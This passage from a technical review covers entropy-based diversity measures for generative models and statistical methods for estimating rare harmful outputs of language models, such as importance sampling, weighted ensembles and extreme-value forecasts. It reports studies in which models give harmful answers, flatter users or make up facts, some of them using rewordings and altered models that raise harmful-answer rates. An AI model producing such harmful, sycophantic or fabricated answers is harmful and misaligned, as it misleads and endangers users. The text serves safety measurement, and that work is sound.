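The finite training set explains little of this gap directly. If a generator replayed ImageNet's million or so training images at random, only about 1% of 20,000 outputs would be repeats, so it would score almost as high as fresh photographs. Real generators fall 10% to 35% short, so most of the loss must happen when they learn from the training set.

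Farnia and colleagues' own experiment supports the same conclusion. They trained the generator StyleGAN-XL on all of ImageNet, half of it and a tenth of it, and its Vendi score fell from 2,203 to 1,432 to 255. If the generator had simply replayed the smallest set, of 100,000 images, only about 9% of 20,000 outputs would have been repeats, which could not lower the score by nearly that much. A shortage of data clearly reduces diversity, but mainly because the generator learns less well from fewer images.

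### Raising the entropy again

Farnia and colleagues propose to correct the bias by pushing a generator towards higher entropy. Because entropy is concave, the distributions with at least a given entropy form a convex set. Moving an outside point to the nearest point in a convex set brings it closer to every member of the set. So if the real distribution belongs to the high-entropy set, moving the model to the nearest distribution in that set brings it closer to the real one, or at least no further away.

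They describe three ways to apply this. A developer can add an entropy bonus to the training loss. While a diffusion model turns noise into an image, a program can also nudge the unfinished image away from earlier images that resemble it. The third method leaves the generator alone and gives its finished images unequal weights q, chosen to minimise

(q − u)ᵀ K (q − u) − λ H(q)

Here u is the vector of equal weights, K is the similarity matrix, H(q) is the spectral entropy of the weighted images, and λ sets how much diversity counts.

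Nudging raised the Vendi score of one diffusion model from 604 to 751, about an eighth of the way to the real images' score of 1,748. Reweighting raised a face generator's score from 210 to 248. In both tests, the measured distance between generated and real images also decreased.

The guarantee holds only for the nearest distribution with higher entropy, which Farnia and colleagues did not compute exactly. Higher entropy alone can make a model much worse, as happened with GPT-2 at a training temperature of 1.5. Reweighting also cannot recover rare outputs that the generator has stopped producing, because it only redistributes weight among existing images.

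New real data can restore lost outputs. When 10% of each generation's training text was human writing, Srivastava's GPT-2 ended with a perplexity of 82, compared with 437 without it and 50 at the start, though it also received more training steps. Which outputs return seems to depend on the data added. Human text added in the eighth generation restored 0.92 bits of richness when it came from the same novel as the evaluation text, but 0.21 bits when it came from the King James Bible.

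### Repeated sequences in human and model text

Word frequencies do not depend on the order of words. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) instead counts blocks of consecutive characters. For example, "banana" contains five two-character blocks, "ba", "an", "na", "an" and "na". Three of these are distinct, so two are repeats.

The number of repeats leads directly to Rényi entropies. If a text has T blocks of a given length and block w has probability p_w, the expected number of repeats is approximately

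Σ_w ( T² p_w² / 2 − T³ p_w³ / 6 + … )

The terms contain the same sums of powers as the entropies of order 2, 3 and so on. Tanaka-Ishii computed the entropies of orders 2, 3 and 4 for every block length m, corrected for the length of the text, and fitted two curves to their growth. The logarithm of the effective number of blocks is proportional to m^β in one fit and to (log m)^γ in the other. A higher exponent means that longer blocks keep bringing in new material and the text reuses less of what it already contains.

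The comparison covered 100 long stories from each of four GPT models and, for each model, 100 Project Gutenberg books of similar length. The table shows the average exponents at order 2.

| Model | β, model | β, human | γ, model | γ, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.40 | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 1.04 | 0.88 |

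GPT-3.5 Turbo reused sequences more than human writers did, while the two GPT-5 models reused them less. Tanaka-Ishii suggests that human writers return to earlier expressions over long distances in a way the models do not. The models' stories also varied less from one another than the books did, which is unsurprising because each model wrote all its stories from the same prompt.

This method can't show whether a model has lost rare expressions, because the model could stop using thousands of them without visibly changing the exponents. At order α, the method leaves out every block that occurs fewer than α times, so blocks that appear only once never enter the calculation. Tanaka-Ishii draws conclusions about rare patterns from the differences between orders 4 and 2, but even order 2 depends mainly on common blocks.

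### Low-order Vendi scores

Vendi Scores of order below 1 should be better suited to detecting the loss of rare outputs. *Cousins of the Vendi Score* proposed using orders other than 1 for collections in which some groups are much rarer than others.

This works in an ideal case. Suppose a model produces ten equally common kinds of output and one rare kind with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and that outputs have similarity 1 within a kind and 0 between kinds. Without the rare kind, the score is 10 at every order. Adding it raises the score to 10.70 at order 0.1, 10.06 at order 1 and 10.02 at order 2.

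However, real outputs of one kind are never identical, and their small differences add many small eigenvalues. Suppose these differences account for 1% of the spectrum, divided equally among about as many eigenvalues as there are samples. The next table shows how much the rare kind then raises the score in a sample of 5,000, and how much the score rises just from enlarging the sample to 20,000.

| Order | Rare kind added, ideal case | Rare kind added, with small differences | Sample grows from 5,000 to 20,000 |
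|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.0% | 0.04% | 298% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.2% | below 0.001% |

At order 0.1, the small differences mask the rare kind almost completely, just as thousands of improbable tokens mask a single one at low orders.

Practical sample sizes make this worse. With a Gaussian kernel, Farnia and colleagues found that even the order-1 score was still rising at the practical limit of 20,000 samples, and lower-order scores should take longer to converge. With a cosine kernel, a rare group cannot add another nonzero eigenvalue once the other samples span all the dimensions.

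A group must also appear in the sample to affect the measured entropy, whatever the order. Among 20,000 outputs, a group with a frequency of 1 in 20,000 is absent 37% of the time, and one with a frequency of 1 in a million is absent 98% of the time.

When an experimenter already knows which group might disappear, counting its outputs is far more sensitive than any entropy. If a model used a certain dialect in 1 of every 1,000 answers and its behaviour had not changed, the chance of finding no dialect in 3,000 new answers would be only 5%. Counting requires a way to recognise the dialect but no similarity matrix, and variation among the other answers does not affect it. For groups that nobody has thought to look for, the Good–Turing estimate at least shows whether the tail as a whole is shrinking. Counting becomes impractical for behaviours that occur once in a million answers, because the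 same test would need about three million samples. The next section describes methods for estimating such small probabilities.

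## Estimating the probability of rare behaviours

Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to some question once in 10,000 times, and a developer wants to measure this. Shannon's rule for two-stage choices shows how little such answers affect the entropy. If their total probability is ε, they change it by

h(ε) + ε(H_harm − H_rest)

where h(ε) is the entropy of whether an answer is harmful, and H_harm and H_rest are the entropies within the harmful answers and within all the others. At ε = 0.0001, the first term is 0.0015 bits. If the harmful answers have an entropy of 30 bits and the others 20, the second term is 0.001 bits.

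If the surprisal of an answer has a standard deviation of 10 bits, estimating its average, the entropy, to within 0.0015 bits takes about 44 million sampled answers. Even the exact entropy would not help much in estimating the probability of a harmful reply, because a harmless joke with the same probability would add about as much entropy. The Good–Turing estimate has a similar limitation, since it also covers harmless unseen answers. The developer therefore has to define the behaviour first, usually with a program that judges each answer, and then estimate the behaviour's probability directly.

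### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest estimate of the probability of a harmful answer is the share of harmful answers in a sample of N. If the true probability is μ, the standard error of this estimate is √(μ(1 − μ)/N). When μ is small, the relative error, which is the standard error divided by μ, is about 1/√(Nμ). Since Nμ is the expected number of harmful answers, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 of them. This takes about a million samples if the probability is one in 10,000, and about 100 million if it is one in a million.

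A sample with no harmful answers still gives an upper limit on μ, the probability of a harmful answer. The chance of N harmless answers in a row is (1 − μ)^N, which is 5% when μ is about 3/N. After 10,000 harmless answers, a developer can be 95% confident only that μ is below about 3 in 10,000.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested how much harmful behaviour can be missed by sampling only one answer per request. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1. A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

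| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Mistakes by the judge could account for some of the increase. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved. This judge's error rate is probably lower, at least on Olmo-3-7B, where a uniform rate of one in 50,000 would explain the whole 17.9%. But every method in this section estimates how often the judge flags an answer, so the judge's error rate has to be well below the probability of interest.

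### Importance sampling and Rényi divergence

Importance sampling draws answers from a second distribution, q, in which the event is common, and then corrects for the change. If p is the original model's distribution, each sampled answer x gets the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimate is the average weight, with harmless answers counted as zero:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ_i h(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Here h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average because q cancels out when q(x) · h(x) p(x)/q(x) is summed over all answers, leaving the sum of h(x) p(x), which is μ. This requires q to give nonzero probability to every harmful answer that p can produce.

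Suppose there is only one harmful answer, with a probability of 0.0001 under p and 0.5 under q. It has a weight of 0.0002 and makes up about half of the sample. Harmless answers count as zero, so the average is about 0.0001. With 100 samples from q, the standard error is 10% of the true probability, while sampling directly from p would need a million samples for the same precision.

The variance of the estimate depends on the average squared weight, or second moment:

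E_q[(p/q)²] = Σ_x p(x)² / q(x) = exp(D_2(p‖q))

D_2 is the order-2 Rényi divergence. It belongs to the family of measures that Rényi derived, alongside his entropies, for the information gained when one distribution replaces another:

D_α(p‖q) = (1 / (α − 1)) · log Σ_x p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α)

If q is uniform over k outcomes, D_2 equals log k minus the order-2 entropy of p.

When estimating μ, only the weights of harmful answers matter. Let r be the original model's distribution restricted to harmful answers and rescaled, so that r(x) = p(x)/μ. A harmful answer then has the weight μ r(x)/q(x), and the variance of the estimate, divided by μ², is

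(exp(D_2(r‖q)) − 1) / N

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) proves the same result in terms of the chi-squared divergence, which equals exp(D_2) − 1.

The table applies the formula to an event with a probability of one in 10,000.

| Sampling distribution q | exp(D_2) | Samples for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
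| Half harmful, in the right proportions | 2 | 100 |
| Only harmful, in the right proportions | 1 | 1 |
| Half harmful, but one kind of harmful answer stays rare | 1,002 | 100,000 |

The third row is the ideal case. Every weight equals μ, so one sample would be enough, but computing the weight requires already knowing μ.

### Heavy-tailed weights

The last row of the table has two kinds of harmful answer. The first has a probability of 0.00009 under p and 0.5 under q. The second has a probability of 0.00001 under both, because whoever designed q overlooked it. Order-2 entropy is insensitive to rare outcomes, but order-2 divergence can depend almost entirely on them if q gives them too little probability, since q is in the denominator. Here the second kind contributes 1,000 of the 1,002.

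About 99% of runs with 1,000 samples contain no answer of the second kind. Their estimates are close to 0.00009, which is 10% too low. In most of the remaining runs, a single such answer with a weight of 1 raises the estimate to about 0.00109, almost 11 times the true value. The average over many runs is correct, but a typical run gives an estimate that is too low and shows no sign of the problem. If the second kind made up 90% of the event, a typical estimate would be a tenth of the true value.

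Researchers often check the weights w_i of the harmful answers by computing an effective sample size, (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i², which is the participation ratio, or effective number of order 2. It drops when a few weights dominate, but it cannot reveal that a kind of answer is missing. In the typical run above, about 500 harmful answers have equal weights, so the effective sample size is about 500 even though the run missed a kind of harmful answer.

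Longer answers make the weights more uneven. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains that an answer's weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences accumulate. Rényi divergences add up over independent tokens, so if each token contributes 0.01 nats to D_2, the second moment of the weights is about 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 22,000 after 1,000.

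### Harmful answers to a fixed prompt

Angell and colleagues build their sampling distribution from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. To limit the weights, they mix the altered model's next-token probabilities with the original's. If the original has a share a of the mixture, no token can contribute a ratio above 1/a. They can also limit the weights by switching to the original model after a set number of tokens, because every later token then contributes a ratio of exactly 1.

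Angell and colleagues tune these settings on a tenth of the requests and use the same settings for every request. The tuning minimises the order-1 Rényi divergence between the ideal distribution r and the sampling distribution. The order-2 divergence, which determines the variance, is never smaller than the order-1 divergence and can still be large after tuning. In their tests, however, the tuned settings gave a lower mean squared error than the alternatives they tried.

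They report that importance sampling matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. To validate the method, they compared estimates from 1,000 weighted samples with estimates from 10,000 plain ones for the 313 requests and five models, and most pairs agreed closely.

This is good evidence for probabilities of one in 1,000 or more, but much weaker evidence at one in 10,000, where the plain sample contains only one harmful answer on average. One harmful answer in a sample of 10,000 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a probability between one in 400,000 and one in 1,800. The comparison also excludes requests for which the plain sample had no harmful answers. A request with a true probability of one in 100,000 would usually be excluded, and if it were included, the plain estimate would be at least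 ten times too high.

They also estimated how often two models flatter users or make up facts when answering leading but harmless questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues point out that Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the behaviour to build and tune its sampling distribution, and these are hard to find when the behaviour is very rare. They instead train a copy of the model to serve as q, using a score that can improve before the behaviour has ever occurred. During training, they monitor the effective sample size and keep the copy closer to the original when the importance weights become too uneven.

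They tested it on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 and a Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters. They chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as certain tokens appearing in the output. The reference values are therefore more reliable than estimates based on a handful of sampled hits, but the events are simpler than most harmful behaviour.

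For token events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, after accounting for training. Its estimates were still imprecise. With 128 samples from the trained GPT-2 copy, the 95th-percentile error for events with probabilities below one in 10 million averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. If the true probability were one in 100 million, the estimate could easily be one in 6 million or one in 1.6 billion. Plain sampling with 128 samples would almost always give an estimate of zero.

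Yang and colleagues use this percentile because a limited number of runs may not include the rare, very large errors that dominate a mean squared error. The percentile is more stable, but it does not measure how large the worst 5% of errors are.

### Risk across many prompts

An estimate for one prompt may not apply even to a rewording of it. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. For one request, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. For another, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%.

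The high estimates seem to be real, since plain sampling from the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers at about the predicted rates. However, the highest of the 25 estimates is partly due to chance, and plain sampling could not confirm a value as low as 5 in a trillion.

A developer therefore also needs to know how risk varies across prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified version of this problem in *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models*. They drew random inputs from a specified distribution and asked how often a model's most likely next token would be a particular rare one. The output is fixed for each input, so all the randomness comes from the inputs. One of their methods applies importance sampling to the inputs, favouring those that give the target token a high score. Another extrapolates from the model's internal activations.

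Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, estimated the probability of a behaviour separately for many prompts and used the riskiest ones to predict how extreme the risks would become among far more prompts. This relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent prompts has a higher risk is

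1 − F(τ)^n

If one prompt in 1,000 exceeds τ, this chance is 63% for 1,000 prompts and over 99% for 5,000.

F is hard to estimate beyond the largest observed value. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a risk above 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has a risk above 0.001. If this pattern continued, one in 10,000 would have a risk above 0.01, and one in 10 million would have a risk above 10, which is impossible. The curve must therefore bend somewhere, but the data near the observed maximum may not show where.

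Sampling enough answers for every prompt would have taken a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues used the probability of one chosen output as a proxy for the behaviour. Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the proxy with importance-sampling estimates. They split the 7,725 reworded requests at random into 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand in for later use, and found that the first group's risks predicted the second group's maximum well. A random split puts different wordings of the same request in both groups, so the test shows only that the method can predict risk for new wordings and leaves new subjects untested. The second group was also only about twice as large as the first, so the test required little extrapolation.

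### Models that return only text

Importance sampling over answers needs the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It uses greedy decoding, so that each prompt has one answer, and treats the prompt as random. To generate a prompt, the method draws a vector from a Gaussian distribution and uses a fixed formula to turn it into a series of points in another model's embedding space. The token nearest to each point becomes part of the prompt.

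They measured two behaviours that waste computation, answer length and repetition. They scored repetition as 1 minus the product of the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences. If half of the sequences of each length are distinct, the score is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

To reach very long or repetitive answers, the method divides one rare event into a chain of more common ones:

1. Draw N prompts and measure how severe each answer is.
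2. Set a threshold that a fixed share of the answers, such as the most severe 10%, meets.
3. Make small random changes to the vectors behind those prompts, keeping only changes whose answers still meet the threshold, until there are N prompts again.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until enough answers reach the target severity, then multiply the shares together.

For example, if each of three rounds keeps 10% of the prompts, and 30% of the final answers reach the target, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. With 100 independent prompts per round, the relative error in each round would be about 30%. The real error is likely to be larger, because the new prompts are variations on a few old ones.

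Eshra and colleagues found severe cases in all 12 models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 queries. The estimated probabilities varied substantially with the model used to build the prompts. Token strings chosen this way may not resemble anything a user would write, and Eshra and colleagues say the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in practice. The results are better suited to comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

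### Weighted ensembles

Weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues adapted from molecular simulation, draws every token from the original model but saves effort by generating more continuations of partial answers that look likely to lead to the event. Suppose 100 partial answers each have a weight of 0.01. At a checkpoint, a program sorts them into 98 ordinary answers and 2 promising ones, then resamples each group to 50 members. Each group keeps its total weight, so each ordinary answer now has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196 and each promising one has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If 5 of the promising answers become harmful and no others do, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

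The estimate is correct on average no matter how the program sorts the answers, because resampling never changes a group's total weight. But the sorting affects the variance, and a poor guide can make the method worse than plain sampling. For example, splitting answers at random into groups of 90% and 10%, and giving each group equal effort, raises a checkpoint's contribution to the variance by 64%.

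Liu and colleagues tried attention entropy as one guide. Each attention head divides its attention among the preceding tokens in shares that add up to 1, and the Shannon entropy of these shares is low if the head concentrates on a few tokens. They group similar partial answers using the list of entropies over all heads and layers. This list only needs to separate answers with different chances of becoming harmful, not measure harmfulness itself. Other guides use the hidden states or the score from the program that judges the final answer. Liu and colleagues usually switch from an internal guide to the score partway through, because the score is not very informative about the first few words.

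They tested these guides on a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The event was a toxic continuation of a given opening, and each run had 14,336 samples. The table shows results for an opening whose estimated probability of a toxic continuation is 1.24 in 100,000. The gain is the number of samples that plain sampling would need for the same precision, divided by the number used. The gains in the first two rows are calculated from the spread in the same way.

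| Method or guide | Mean estimate, per 100,000 | Spread between runs | Error of the mean | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted SMC, a trained particle method | 1.37 | 4.31 | 10.5% | 0.47 |
| Importance sampling | 1.67 | 3.72 | 34.7% | 0.63 |
| Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 72.8% | 0.18 |
| Ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 49.7% | 0.38 |
| Ensemble, last token's state in layers 3 and 4 | 1.25 | 2.07 | 1.0% | 2.02 |
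| Ensemble, average state in layer 4 | 1.29 | 2.00 | 4.2% | 2.16 |

These small errors are for an average over 40 runs, not for a single run. For the last guide, the standard deviation between runs is about 160% of the true value, and the average over 40 runs has a standard error of about 25%. The reference value is also uncertain by nearly 30%, because it comes from 13 toxic stories among about a million. The data therefore can't distinguish between errors of 1%, 4% and 10%.

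A poor guide can still give a small error. For another opening, the score alone had an error of 0.6%, the lowest of the methods compared, but its gain was below 1. The gain is a better basis for comparison. The selected hidden-state guides had gains above 1 for all four openings. A gain of 2 is useful but modest, since it halves the number of samples needed.

For larger models, Liu and colleagues used the average hidden state of the final layer as the early guide instead of attention entropy, because the hidden state had been comparatively reliable in the story tests. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests with 1,024 samples per run. The mean estimate over five runs again had lower errors than the other methods, for example 13.9% on a disinformation request, compared with 30.9% for importance sampling. But the spread between runs was 0.52 percentage points, about the same as the standard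 error of 0.50 points that plain sampling would have with 1,024 samples. At a probability of 2.6%, the event is probably too common for the method to help.

The comparison also puts importance sampling at a disadvantage, because the method had to spend 768 of its 1,024 samples on tuning for each request, whereas Angell and colleagues tune once for a whole set of requests.

### When the event or the inputs change

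After a test, a developer may decide to count more kinds of answer as harmful. Liu and colleagues simulated this by lowering the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the event's probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Using the old samples, they got an estimate that was 58% too low with importance sampling and one that was off by 1.2% with the ensemble guided by layer 4. The importance sampler had concentrated on the original event and rarely produced the newly included stories. The ensemble still drew from the original model, so its weights remained valid for any event.

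A change in the inputs affects every method, because each estimate holds only for the inputs and decoding settings behind it.

| Method | Inputs | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over answers, weighted ensembles | one fixed prompt | random |
| Wu and Hilton's method | random inputs from a specified distribution | the most likely token |
| Extreme-value forecasts | prompts drawn from the expected use | a probability for each prompt |
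| Nested sampling of text-only models | artificial prompts built from random vectors | greedy |

Suppose a model's risk of producing a rare behaviour is one in a million on most prompts and 10% on one prompt in 10,000. Its average risk is 1.1 in 100,000. If the risky prompts become 1% of the total, the average rises to one in 1,000, although the model has not changed. With separate estimates for each type of prompt, a developer can recalculate the average for the new mix. This does not work for types of prompt that were absent from the evaluation, or for users who search for the riskiest wording.

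Decoding settings matter in the same way. Angell and colleagues' estimates are for a temperature of 1, and a lower temperature or top-p sampling would change the probability of every answer. Top-p sampling could rule out some harmful answers, but it would make the remaining answers more likely.
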